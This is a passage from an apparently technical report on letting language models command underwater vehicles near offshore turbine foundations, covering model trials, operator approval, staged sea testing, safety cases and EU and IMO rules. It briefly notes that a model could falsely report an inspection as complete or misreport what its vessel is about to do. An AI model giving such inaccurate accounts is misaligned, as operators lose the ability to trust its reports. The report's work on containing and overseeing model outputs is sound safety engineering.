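| gemma4:12b | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was by far the best at finding the cause and had the best average score, but in 20 of 30 trials during descent it let a vehicle that could not control its depth continue. A normal dive partly hides this fault because the vehicle's nose is already down and its depth is increasing. Gemma never made that mistake because it aborted every trial, including those in which the vehicle could have continued. An owner who cares most about getting the vehicle back might prefer Gemma's errors, but a fixed rule to abort after any alarm would make the same decisions without a language model.

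Software with a simple rule, to abort when the elevator stays at its mechanical stop for several seconds, might have done better than all four. It would probably have separated the large shift from the small one, because the large shift held the elevator at its stop and the small one left it room to move. The rule would miss some other faults, so the model may still be useful for diagnosis, but the decision to abort should not depend on the model's answer.

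The local models were also slow, with median times ranging from about 45 seconds for Gemma to about 250 seconds for the larger models. A vehicle diving at 30 degrees and 1.45 metres per second descends 33 metres in 45 seconds and 181 metres in 250 seconds, so the autopilot must stop the descent before the model starts to answer. Even a small model uses a lot of power. Halba and colleagues note that running one on board can more than double a low-power AUV's idle power consumption.

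On a tethered vehicle, the model can help a person find the cause instead. Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, describe AURA, a system from Heriot-Watt University that advises the operator but cannot move the vehicle. A simulated BlueROV2 in Stonefish receives the same commands as the real one. AURA compares their measurements and raises an alarm when the difference is too large:

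(x − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(x − μ) > threshold

Here x is the latest set of measurements, μ is their normal average and Σ describes how they usually vary together. An error of 10 centimetres counts for more in a measurement that normally varies by 1 centimetre than in one that varies by 20.

A small language model then describes the difference in words. In one example, the vehicle's heading is 35 degrees when it should be 2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, searches manuals and forums, suggests causes and discusses them with the operator. If the operator confirms magnetic interference, AURA stores the case, and the next time the description includes large metal structures as a possible cause, which would help beside a steel foundation.

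Buchholz and colleagues tested AURA on a real BlueROV2 in a tank while they pushed it or blocked its movement. They ran five trials for each of three fault types. With five stored cases, the average number of exchanges before a diagnosis fell from 6.2 to 1.8. An expert's score for how specific the descriptions were rose from 2.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

Both measures favour the version with stored cases. A score of 3 required using a stored case. The conversation ended when the operator was more than 90% confident, so a persuasive wrong answer would also have shortened it. A more demanding test would use a fault that resembles a stored case but has a different cause, such as a failed thruster that turns the vehicle the way a snagged tether does.

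AURA also updates its baseline for normal behaviour as currents change, though only while the operator confirms that all is well. This should reduce false alarms, but a fault that grows slowly could become part of the baseline if the operator doesn't notice it.

### What an operator can approve in time

The designs above all leave some decisions to a person, and how much that helps depends on how long the person has to decide. In the earlier example with 2 metres of visibility, the operator had only three seconds, which is too short to read a tool call, look at the video and make a sound decision. Human approval works for steps that can wait, such as leaving a holding position to begin the approach. Between those steps, the speed cap and the switch have to protect the vehicle.

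An operator can confirm that the divers are on the boat, that the client wants the north side and that the photograph is sharp. The operator is unlikely to notice that a 34-second move is too long in the present current or that a depth has the wrong sign, which software can check. It would help if the request for approval showed the consequence as well as the call, for example "Stops 3 metres from the north face. Current 0.2 metres per second towards the structure. Divers not confirmed clear." Silence must never count as approval. If no answer comes within a set time, the vehicle should hold position, and after a longer time it should go home.

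Asking an operator to approve too many calls can make approval worthless. In the test by Ellis and colleagues, nearly half of Qwen2.5's calls needed correction, which would keep an operator alert but also busy. With a model that is rarely wrong, the operator may approve weeks of correct calls and stop reading them. Suppose a model gets one call in 100 wrong and an attentive operator catches nine errors in ten, so that one call in 1,000 is an error that gets through. If habit lowers the catch rate to half, one call in 200 is. A more accurate model can therefore reduce the errors that get through by less than its own error rate suggests.

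False alarms add to the operator's workload. If a detector such as AURA's tests the measurements once a second and wrongly flags one normal reading in 1,000, the operator gets between three and four false alarms an hour. Each one distracts the operator from the video, and after a few the operator may start to dismiss them.

Celi and colleagues recommend judging language-model support by operator workload, time to diagnosis and the quality of decisions. The Pisa researchers say their language interface reduces the operator's mental load, but they do not report measuring it. The AURA tests counted exchanges instead of measuring effort or time.

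A developer can use the simulator to measure how much an operator overtrusts the model, by mixing a few known bad decisions, such as an approach from the wrong side, into a long series of good ones. The share of bad decisions that the operator approves is a rough estimate of the share that would be approved at sea. The test should use the real screen, the usual length of shift and the operator's other duties, because someone who expects planted errors and has nothing else to do will catch more of them than a pilot at the end of a long day.

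## Moving from the simulator to the tank and the sea

A simulator contains only the uncertainties that someone has put into it. Real water adds many more at once, so if the first dive at sea fails, it can be hard to tell which one caused the failure. Moving from the simulator to the sea in stages that each add only a few uncertainties is safer.

| Stage | New uncertainty | What the language model may command | Evidence for moving on | What sends the team back |
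|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The model's output, the wrappers and the autopilot | Every function on its list, since nothing real can move | No broken limit in the planned number of random scenarios | A broken limit, or a failure nobody can explain |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The vehicle's own computer, wiring and timing | The same functions, with the vehicle on a bench | The same results as before on the same scenarios, with processing power to spare | A late command, a reversed thruster or a restart |
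| Tank | Real motion, real sensors and the tether | Approved tool calls at low speed, with a pilot ready to take over | Speeds and stopping distances within the range already simulated | Motion outside that range, or an abort that fails |
| Sheltered water | Drift, murk and poorer position estimates | Nothing at first, then approved calls around virtual obstacles | No dangerous proposal in a number of dives fixed beforehand | A dangerous proposal that the software checks would have passed |
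| Open sea | Stronger currents, waves, other vessels and slow recovery | Nothing at first, then approved calls | Enough clean dives to support a safety case for the intended use | Any condition outside the tested range |

The model has less authority at the fourth stage because its earlier test results came from clear water with accurate position data. A team that has to return to an earlier stage should choose the earliest one that can reproduce the fault. This is often the simulator, where tests are easy to repeat.

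### A real vehicle in a simulated ocean

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the mission software runs on the vehicle's own computer while the vehicle sits on a bench and a simulator models the ocean. Braden Meyers and Joshua Mangelson of Brigham Young University describe one method in *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean*. They used the CougUV, a torpedo-shaped AUV that their laboratory built.

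HoloOcean calculates what the depth sensor, compass and other instruments would measure. A bridge program publishes these readings on the same ROS 2 topics, and at the same rates, as the real instruments' software. The vehicle's computer processes them as it would real readings and calculates an angle for each fin. It sends the angles to the real fins, which turn on the bench, and to HoloOcean, which calculates how the vehicle would have moved. The cycle repeats with new readings.

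Meyers and Mangelson used more than 50 simulated runs to tune the depth controller and check that the fins turned the right way. They then tested the vehicle in a pool and a reservoir. Its depth response was close to the simulated one, and the same settings kept it at a fixed height above a sloping bed. The heading response matched less well at the surface, where small waves left the top fin partly out of the water, an effect HoloOcean did not model. Neither the simulation nor the reservoir contained much current, so the agreement is little evidence of how the vehicle would perform at a tidal site.

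They also measured the load on the vehicle's computer. The processor averaged 27.4% of its capacity in the reservoir and 26.5% for the same mission on the bench, where the instruments' own software was not running. Bench tests therefore slightly understate the load. This measurement matters more for a language-model system, because a model on the same computer can take memory and processing time from the planner or the speed cap. The developer should run the bench test with the model under its heaviest load and check that every other program still meets its deadlines.

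Bench tests leave out the real instruments and usually the thrusters' effect. A BlueROV2's thrusters rely on water for lubrication, so they should run only briefly in air. A brief run shows which way each thruster turns but nothing about its thrust.

### The same software in Gazebo and the tank

*Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* describes the BlueROV2 platform from KTH in Stockholm, which runs the same programs in the Gazebo simulator and in the tank, making it easier to move from one to the other.

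Identical interfaces let the programs exchange messages with the vehicle as they do with the simulator, so a misspelt topic, a missing message or a wrong data type will usually appear in Gazebo before it can cause trouble in water. But matching interfaces do not show that the messages mean the same thing physically. A request for 42 newtons has the same format whether the vehicle then moves at 0.5 metres per second or 0.4. A position message also has the same format whether it comes from Gazebo, which has the exact position, or from a DVL whose estimate has drifted by 5 metres.

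In the tank, underwater cameras tracked the KTH vehicle and sent it its position through a cable. In the docking test described earlier, it stopped 7 centimetres from its target, but with a heading and tilt error of 10.9 degrees. If all of that error were in the heading, a camera 3 metres from the turbine foundation would point at a spot

3 × tan(10.9°) ≈ 0.58 metres

to one side of its target. The photograph might still be usable, but a distance score alone would hide the error.

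The tracking system also lost the vehicle several times, once for 1.19 seconds. In that time the vehicle would have moved about 12 centimetres at docking speed, or 60 centimetres at half a metre per second. At sea it would have no tracking cameras. Before the vehicle leaves the tank, the developer can have it navigate using only the instruments it will have at sea, and use the cameras only to measure its error. The KTH controller assumed that there was no current, so that assumption needs a separate test.

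A tank can also reproduce some of the difficulties found at sea. For *UnderwaterVLA*, the researchers dimmed the lights and added a fine mineral powder, which reduced image contrast by 65% at a range of 1.5 metres. When a version of their system that used a single model lost sight of its target, it kept repeating its last command, "forward", and overshot the goal. This fault would probably not have appeared in clear water. The developer should therefore cover the camera, or cloud the water, partway through an approach and check that the vehicle stops.

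Training in moving water is useful too. The best learned controller in *Embodied at Sea*, which scored the 93.3% mentioned earlier, had trained on both calm and turbulent pool runs. The next best scored 75.6% on the same measure. Those figures would match 42 and 34 successes out of 45. The gap may have other causes, since the two controllers also received different inputs.

### Real water with virtual obstacles

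The harbour trials in Marseille show how to move a robot into real water without adding every risk at once. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* reports that a learned controller drove a real BlueROV2 Heavy around obstacles that existed only in a 3D computer model of the harbour. The controller was a small neural network trained by trial and error, not a language model. It repeatedly chose one of seven changes of heading, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right.

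The researchers first compared it in simulation with the Dynamic Window Approach, a conventional planner that tries out a set of possible short moves and picks the best. They tested both on the same 100 random layouts of ten obstacles.

| Outcome | Learned controller | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the exit | 55% | 8% |
| Hit an obstacle | 17% | 76% |
| Left the permitted area | 28% | 16% |

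The conventional planner did so badly that it may have been poorly configured. The learned controller had averaged about 74% during training. Its test score was lower, probably because the test layouts were harder than the training ones, as the paper suggests. The paper also offers chance as an explanation, but if the true rate were 70%, a score of 55 or lower would occur only about once in a thousand tests.

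A controller that hits something in one run out of six is not ready for trials near real steel structures, so the harbour trial used virtual obstacles. Acoustic positioning located the vehicle, and software placed it in the 3D model. The controller received distances to the virtual obstacles and sent real steering commands back through the cable. If it steered into a virtual obstacle, the vehicle would pass through open water.

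The paper reports that the real paths resembled the simulated ones, with limited deviations that it attributes mainly to noisy acoustic positions and uncertainty about how the vehicle moves. These results are qualitative, and the paper gives no number of runs, success rate or closest approach. They show that positioning, steering and communication worked together in a harbour, but not that the vehicle could detect an obstacle, which it never had to do, or cope with water swirling around one.

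The same method suits a language model. The developer can place a virtual turbine foundation in an open part of a harbour, have `locate` return the foundation's position, and give the real instruction. The camera will show only water, so the developer must render the language model's images from the 3D model. Position error limits what the test can prove. If acoustic positions may be wrong by a metre, a vehicle that appears to pass 1.4 metres from the virtual face may have passed only 0.4 metres from it. The vehicle could also hit the real harbour walls or moored boats, and the Marseille controller left its simulated area in 28% of runs, so a separate monitor has to keep the vehicle inside the test area.

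### Language models that have reached the water

The simplest way to use a language model at sea is to have it plan the mission before the dive and give it no control once the vehicle is under way. In Word2Wave, the model generates the whole route, the operator checks the mission on a map, and the AUV's ordinary software then runs it.

In Word2Wave's user study, people programmed missions in less than a tenth of the time they needed with conventional interfaces. They gave it a usability score of 76.25 out of 100, and the average on the usual scale is about 68. These figures are good, but they measure convenience, and a convenient interface can still produce a wrong mission. A wrong depth is harder to spot on a flat map than a wrong turn, because the line would look the same if the model wrote a depth of 100 metres instead of 10. The operator could use some of the time saved to run the mission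 in a simulator.

Navies are trying out similar roles. Quwa, a defence news site, describes a South Korean exercise in 2026 in which a language model received an order in ordinary language and wrote a plan for finding mines off Busan. Two uncrewed surface vessels, an AUV and a crewed minesweeper took part. Quwa does not describe the model steering any of them. In Britain, the company Marine AI planned to test a language model on a 12-metre uncrewed surface vessel near Plymouth and Portsmouth, according to RINA's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice*. That model is meant to talk to other ships, and it could still cause harm by misreporting what its own vessel is about to do.

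*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lake trial in China in which a language model had authority during the mission of a 1.8-metre AUV. The model proposed waypoints, a turning radius and a speed. A program called the solver checked that the route stayed inside the lake, that the speed was permitted and that the vehicle could turn that tightly. Conventional software moved the rudders.

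For the fault test, the researchers removed the lower rudder before launch. They started the vehicle on a route with turns of 4 metres radius, although they estimated that it needed about 10 metres without that rudder. When the vehicle had been more than 3 metres off course for half a second, the software called the model, which proposed a radius of 12 metres and cut the speed from 2 knots to 1. The solver accepted the plan and the vehicle completed its route. With both rudders fitted, it finished a similar route without a false alarm.

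This is one of the few outdoor trials in which a language model changed an underwater vehicle's route during a mission, and the division of labour is sensible. But it is weak evidence of reliability, because the paper appears to report one run in each condition. The prompt also included the limits that the solver would enforce, so the model may have just picked a radius above a stated minimum. The new plan halved the speed and tripled the radius, which cut the sideways acceleration in the turn (u²/R, for speed u and radius R) to a twelfth. A fixed rule to make those two changes after a persistent error would have produced the same plan. Because the solver accepted the first proposal, the lake trial did not test what happens after a rejection.

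The conditions were also easy. Chen and colleagues want the vehicle to recover after losing contact with shore, but in the trial the model ran on shore and communicated with the vehicle over a wireless link. The vehicle stayed within 30 centimetres of the surface of a still lake, where satellite positioning works. Its receiver had a listed accuracy of 10 metres, much coarser than the 3-metre alarm threshold. The largest error on the run without a fault was 2.8 metres, so a slightly less accurate position reading could have triggered a needless change of route.

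It is unclear which model the team used. One passage describes a model with 10 to 30 billion parameters, but according to another, the team adopted the winner of an earlier comparison, apparently Kimi K2.5, which is far larger. The design's fallback would also be dangerous near a turbine. If the solver keeps rejecting plans, the vehicle holds its last heading at minimum speed, which could take it into the foundation.

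In tanks and pools, models have had more direct control. The two models in *UnderwaterVLA* chose a direction and one of three speeds, and a conventional controller turned each choice into a one-second movement. The vehicle went through a tunnel in four of five trials and reached an object behind an obstacle in three of five. The larger model is meant to work only when the vehicle surfaces, but in the paper's worked example it issued each direction during the run. An untethered vehicle at sea could not rely on a link to that model while submerged.

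*RACAS* (2026) tested one language-model system on several kinds of robot. On a BlueROV2, the system had to find a named box using thruster commands and a single camera. The first tank measured 2 by 1.1 metres, with about 1.2 metres of water. A vehicle nearly half a metre long cannot keep a 1-metre clearance in that space, so the tank could test recognition and steering but not whether the system kept its distance. The researchers then did only five runs in a pool 15 metres square.

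There seems to be no published open-sea trial in which a language model steered an underwater vehicle enough times to establish its failure rate. Neither UROSA's tank trials nor OceanGym's test with a real AUV, both described earlier, was such a trial.

### A trial day at the foundation

Suppose a team is ready to try the turbine instruction at a real foundation 8 metres across. The vehicle is a tethered BlueROV2 Heavy running ArduSub, and a pilot can take over at any time. The team has completed 20 shadow dives in sheltered water, and the model proposed nothing dangerous in any of them.

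The tide sets the timetable. If the current peaks at 0.6 metres per second, its speed t hours from slack water is roughly

U = 0.6·sin(2πt/12.4)

The tidal current stays below 0.2 metres per second for about 40 minutes on either side of slack water. That gives the team two working periods of about 80 minutes each, about six hours apart.

The direction of the current also affects where a vehicle drifts if it loses power. Upstream of the foundation it drifts into the steel, and downstream it sits in the wake, where some of the water flows back towards the structure. If the current runs east or west, a vehicle at the north face drifts past the foundation, but the water speeds up as it goes round. In ideal flow, the speed 3 metres from the side of a cylinder of radius 4 metres is 1 + (4/7)² = 1.33 times the open-water speed, so 0.2 metres per second becomes 0.27.

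| Time | Activity | Who commands the vehicle | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Check the vehicle on deck and simulate the mission with the forecast current | Nobody | The simulated mission breaks a limit |
| 08:50 | Test the aborts 50 metres from the foundation | The pilot, then a hand-written script | An abort fails, or the vehicle stops later than predicted |
| 09:20 | Photograph the north face in shadow operation | The pilot | A dangerous proposal that the checks would have passed |
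| 10:10 | Compare the logs with the simulator | Nobody | A difference larger than the range already simulated |
| 15:05 | Repeat the instruction at a virtual foundation in open water | The language model, with approval for each call | The pilot has to take over |
| 15:40 | Approach the real foundation, pausing at 6 metres before going to 3 | The language model, with approval for each call | A broken limit, or a current above 0.2 metres per second |

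If any of the first five steps ends early, the last one waits for another day.

#### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, suggested earlier for a first system, a pilot drives while the language model only writes the calls it would make. The wrappers and checks process every call as usual, but the software discards the result before it reaches the autopilot. The pilot shouldn't see the calls, because they might change how the pilot drives.

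After the model writes set_depth(10), it needs a reply, but nobody has run the function. The software can wait until the pilot reaches 10 metres and then report success. But if the pilot approaches the foundation before descending, the model may wait for most of the dive. To avoid this, the team can agree the order of steps beforehand, or give the model the current state at each stage and ask for the next call.

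A proposed call that differs from the pilot's action is also not always wrong, since the pilot may go round the foundation to the east when west is just as safe. It is better to check whether each proposed call would have broken a limit, which the developer can do by starting the simulator from the vehicle's recorded state and running the call there. This also reveals mistakes that build on one another, which don't show up in shadow operation because the pilot keeps putting the vehicle back in a sensible place.

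After twenty dives without a dangerous proposal, the team can conclude only that fewer than about 14% of dives contain one, by the method used earlier for counting runs. If each dive produced five calls, the team could count 100 clean calls and claim a limit of 3%, but calls within one dive are not independent. The operator's approval, the speed cap and the emergency switch therefore have to stay in place when the model starts to command the vehicle.

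#### Abort tests and recovery

The team should trigger each abort in the water that day, well away from the structure. One test is to close the planning program while the vehicle is following a target speed of 0.2 metres per second. ArduSub keeps that speed for 3 seconds, so the vehicle travels 0.6 metres and then needs at most another 0.16 metres to stop. If it travels much more than 0.8 metres in total, either the current or a setting differs from what the team assumed.

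To test the battery fail-safe, the team can temporarily raise the voltage threshold above the present reading. The vehicle should begin to surface after 10 seconds. The team then has to restore the threshold and read it back from the autopilot, because a forgotten test setting could end a later dive early. The team also needs to test the pilot's stop control with the language model switched off, since the control must not depend on the model interpreting the word "stop" correctly.

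The team also needs a plan for recovering a dead vehicle. The boat should lie north of the foundation, so that the tether leads away from the steel. If the tether catches, the pilot should drive the vehicle back along it, because hauling from the boat may tighten the loop. If the tether breaks, the vehicle may surface about 40 metres away, as calculated earlier, so someone should watch downstream. A locator beacon with its own battery helps the team find the vehicle if it doesn't surface.

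#### Comparing the logs

The long break between the two periods of slack water leaves time to check the simulator against the morning's data. Suppose the pilot ran the vehicle east and then west in open water with a forward thrust of 42 newtons, and the DVL measured 0.52 metres per second one way and 0.32 the other. The average, 0.42, is the vehicle's speed through the water, compared with the 0.5 that the simulator predicted. Half the difference between the two measurements, 0.1, is the current along that line.

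At 0.42 metres per second, the simulated vehicle needs only 31 newtons. The real drag is therefore about 37% higher, perhaps because of the tether. With the linear part of the drag unchanged, the quadratic coefficient that fits is

(42 − 13.7 × 0.42)/0.42² ≈ 205

in place of 141. The vehicle's top speed falls from 0.73 metres per second to about 0.61, which leaves less thrust in reserve against a current.

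If the earlier simulations varied drag by only 20% either way, this result lies outside the tested range. The table lists that as a reason to stop, so the team should cancel the dives planned for the afternoon, put the new coefficient into the simulator and repeat the random scenarios. The team can still run more shadow dives that afternoon, since the pilot can feel the extra drag and correct for it.

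The team should make the same kind of comparison for position, heading, sensor dropouts and the model's response time. A language model could also help in the support role that Celi and colleagues recommend. It could build a timeline from logs whose clocks and update rates differ, and suggest the most useful checks to make before the next dive. The timeline should include the source log entry for each event, so that an engineer can confirm the event before the vehicle goes back in the water.

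## Arguing that the vehicle is safe to deploy

After enough clean dives, someone has to decide whether the vehicle may do routine work at the foundation. This is often the turbine's owner, who did not run the trials and cannot judge the vehicle's safety from a folder of logs. The developer therefore needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

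### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the parts of such a case, using the example of a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Claims are statements the developer wants others to accept. Arguments connect each claim to the lower-level claims that support it, and evidence, such as a test result, supports the lowest-level claims. A warrant states what a step in the argument depends on, and a defeater is anything that would undo a claim.

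Some arguments split a claim into parts that together establish it (decomposition). Others replace a claim with one that is easier to check (substitution). For the turbine inspection, "the vehicle stays at least 1 metre from the steel" could become "the measured range stays above 1.5 metres". The warrant for this substitution is that the sonar is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres.

The claim also has to fit the decision it supports. RobotCorp's managers had to decide whether to fund more work, so the case claimed only that the company could make a deployment case once it had built the controls and produced the evidence. Similarly, a team that has just finished its shadow dives can argue for approved tool calls at the foundation, but not yet for routine use.

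Researchers and practitioners have criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias and handling uncertainty badly, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). A team that wants to deploy its vehicle will tend to collect results that favour deployment. Having an outsider write the defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) before the trials begin should help.

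### A small case for the 1-metre limit

Suppose the top claim is "No language-model output can bring the vehicle within 1 metre of the structure." The claim covers a tethered BlueROV2 Heavy at one foundation 8 metres across, in a tidal current of up to 0.2 metres per second.

The words "no output" in the claim cover outputs that nobody has seen yet, so no number of failure-free runs with the language model can establish it. The argument has to rest on the parts of the system between the model's output and the vehicle's physical actions.

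| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every command from the model passes through the speed cap | A list of the programs that can write to the autopilot, and failed attempts to send thruster commands and mode changes from the model's account | One command that reaches the autopilot another way |
| The measured clearance is within 0.5 metres of the true one | Sonar ranges compared with known distances, in the tank and at the foundation, at many headings | One larger error within the approved conditions |
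| The cap keeps the true clearance above 1 metre when error and delay stay within their limits | The calculation behind the cap, a simulator search for failures, and tank runs towards a soft wall | One run that ends closer than 1 metre |
| The thrusters can hold the vehicle against the current and the tether | Top speed and tether pull, measured at the site | A current, snag or thruster fault that leaves too little thrust |
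| The vehicle stops in time if the cap's program or its sonar fails | Tests that close the program and unplug the sonar during an approach | A stopping distance longer than the remaining margin |

The last row shows a gap in the design so far. ArduSub keeps following the last target speed for 3 seconds after messages stop. When the measured distance is 2 metres, the true distance may be only 1.5, and the cap allows 0.2 metres per second. If the cap's program crashes at that moment, the vehicle travels another 0.6 metres and could end up 0.9 metres from the steel. The top claim is therefore false until the developer adds a watchdog, a small separate program that orders a stop within about a second of the cap's last message.

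The assumption most likely to fail is that the sonar measures the distance to the nearest steel. A forward beam measures what is in front of the vehicle, but a BlueROV2 can also move sideways and backwards. If the vehicle is a distance d from a round foundation of radius R, a beam pointing at an angle θ away from the nearest steel gives a range of

r = (R + d)·cos θ − √(R² − (R + d)²·sin² θ)

If the foundation has a radius of 4 metres and the vehicle is 1 metre away, the sonar measures 1.2 metres when the beam is 30 degrees off the shortest line to the foundation, and 1.7 metres at 45 degrees. Beyond about 53 degrees, the beam misses the foundation and the sonar detects only open water. At 45 degrees, the cap would let the vehicle approach until the sonar measured 1.5 metres, when the true distance would be 0.92 metres, so the claim would fail even with a perfect sonar. Ladders and pipes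 on the foundation are a further hazard, because a narrow beam can pass above or beside them.

A tester can defeat the claim by finding one heading at which this happens. The developer could then fit sonars that cover every direction. Alternatively, the developer could forbid movement near the foundation unless the vehicle faces it to within 20 degrees, which keeps this error below 10 centimetres. The vehicle would have to measure that angle from the sonar image, because so much steel can disturb the compass.

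The claim covers only collisions caused by an output, so it would still be true if the vehicle lost power and drifted into the foundation. The owner would still care about the damage, so the safety case needs a separate claim about loss of power.

### Proving the model reliable or containing its errors

A developer could instead try to show that the language model almost never proposes a dangerous approach. By the method used earlier, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a dangerous proposal to show with 95% confidence that such proposals occur in fewer than one mission in 10,000. At five minutes each, these runs would take 104 days on one simulator, and the next model update would make the result obsolete.

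Containing the errors takes far less testing. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous approach in 1% of missions, and the speed cap fails to stop 1% of those. If the failures are independent, the vehicle breaks the speed limit in one mission in 10,000. Showing that the two rates are below 1% takes only 299 tests without a failure for each. To test the cap, a tester can replace the language model with a program that always requests full speed towards the steel, so the results remain valid when the model changes.

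The weak point is independence. If a single cause defeats both the model and the cap in a share c of missions, the vehicle breaks the limit in roughly

c + p·q

of them. If c is one in 1,000, the total is 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure for independent failures. Testing the cap on its own may never reveal such a cause.

A shared map is one example. The survey error mentioned earlier put the foundation 2 metres too far south on the map. If the cap used the same map as the planner, it would let the vehicle approach to a calculated 1.5 metres from the north face, and the vehicle would hit the steel before reaching that point. A cap based on sonar range would prevent this, provided the software does not adjust the range to agree with the map.

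Shared software can cause the same harm. If the wrappers and the cap use the same function to convert coordinates, one missing minus sign gives both the same wrong coordinates. Even separate instruments can fail together, for example when bubbles from a boat's propeller block both the sonar and the DVL.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, addresses this problem in its new code for autonomous ships, included in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, designers should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once and rely mainly on independent layers of protection, with the number of layers proportional to the risk.

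The layers are less independent if one of them uses a language model. Obi and colleagues explain that SafeGate, the instruction check described earlier, draws on the international safety standards ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 12100 for machinery. But it relies on a language model to identify hazards, and if the planner uses the same model, both may miss the same hazard.

*ACCESS* (2024) comes closer to the containment argument and includes a case study of an AUV. The AUV's assurance case (a broader term that includes safety cases) contains a formal model of the vehicle's safety controller and evidence from formal verification. Formal verification can cover every input in the model, but the controller would still act on a wrong measurement, as would the safety chip described earlier.

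Containment also covers only what the conventional software measures. The speed cap does not stop the model from photographing the wrong side of the foundation, looping the tether round it or falsely reporting that the inspection is complete. For these failures, the developer needs either further checks or evidence that the model is reliable. The best safety argument for a first system would probably rely on containment for collisions and on measured reliability for inspection quality.

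### What the York guidance offers

Two guides from the University of York help with different parts of the safety case. The first, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives patterns for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a system that brakes for pedestrians.

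*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS assumes offline supervised learning, in which the developer trains a model on labelled examples and then stops training it. A sonar detector trained to find the foundation fits this assumption, so a developer can apply all six stages to it. The assumption does not hold for a general language model bought from a provider. The developer usually cannot inspect the training data, and nobody collected those data for turbine inspections. The stages on scoping, requirements, verification and deployment are still useful, but the case should state that it has no evidence on data and training. This gap is another reason to rely on containment.

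The other guide, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, version 1.1, July 2026), covers the whole vehicle and its surroundings. SACE is an iterative method whose eight stages cover, in order, the operating context and its hazards, requirements, design, failures, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as a method for environments that are complex but known. A foundation that the team has surveyed fits that description better than an unfamiliar wreck does.

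The case should also cover the people involved. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) criticises safety work that concentrates on technical performance and leaves out the organisation around the system. For the turbine inspection, the case should include how long the pilot's shift lasts, who tells the boat's crew that the vehicle is surfacing, and who can cancel a dive when the client is in a hurry.

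There seems to be no published safety case for an underwater vehicle controlled by a language model. The closest current work, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), covers cars whose driving systems are built on vision-language-action models, which turn images and language into actions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers AI more generally and cites templates for "inability arguments", in which the developer shows that a system cannot cause a particular harm. The 1-metre claim has the same form, but it applies to the vehicle as a whole, since the model can still issue a command that would cause a collision.

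### Which rules are binding

The main European Union laws are *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it and the AI Act in July 2026. The IMO has its code for ships, and DNV has rules for underwater vehicles. DNV is a classification society, a private body that checks ships and marine equipment against its own standards.

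| Rule | Legal force | Does it apply to this ROV? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Binding until the Machinery Regulation replaces it | Probably |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Probably |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI | For machinery, through new rules that must apply by 2 August 2028 | Only under the conditions described below |
| IMO code for autonomous surface ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | No |
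| DNV rules for ROVs | Binding if a contract requires them or the owner wants the vehicle classed | Yes, in those cases |
| AMLAS and SACE | Guidance | Yes, as a method |

#### Machinery

A Northern Ireland Assembly document gives the starting date of the Machinery Regulation. According to the document, the 2026 amendment to the regulation also applies in Northern Ireland. Great Britain has its own machinery rules.

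The EU regulation may not cover ROVs. It excludes "seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units" and means of transport on water. According to the recitals, which explain the purpose of the binding articles, the regulation addresses the risks of what machines do, not those of carrying goods, people or animals. An inspection ROV carries only its own equipment, so it is probably machinery. But these passages do not mention underwater vehicles, and an authority might treat an ROV kept aboard a support ship as part of the ship. A developer should ask the national market surveillance authority for a written answer.

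If the regulation applies, adding a language model to a bought ROV may create new duties. According to the recitals, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Adding a language model that can move the vehicle, with a speed cap to contain it, seems to fit this description closely. Whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. People who build a vehicle only for their own use have these duties too, because they count as its manufacturer under the recitals.

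#### The AI Act

Under the 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that is a safety component of a machine, or is itself the machine, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

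A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A language model that turns instructions into tool calls has no such purpose, and the recitals exclude functions intended only for user assistance or automation. Whether its failure endangers people or property may depend on the safety case. If conventional software contains the effects of every dangerous output, the developer can argue that a failure of the model endangers nobody. This reading appears to be untested, and it would fail if the model could send the vehicle towards a diver whom the software does not detect.

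The AI Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, whose requirements apply from 2 December 2027. The list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but a vehicle that only photographs a foundation probably falls outside it. Most organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Developers planning sea trials of AI that may count as high-risk machinery should also check national law, because the amendment lets member states permit real-world testing under their own frameworks.

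#### Ships and classification

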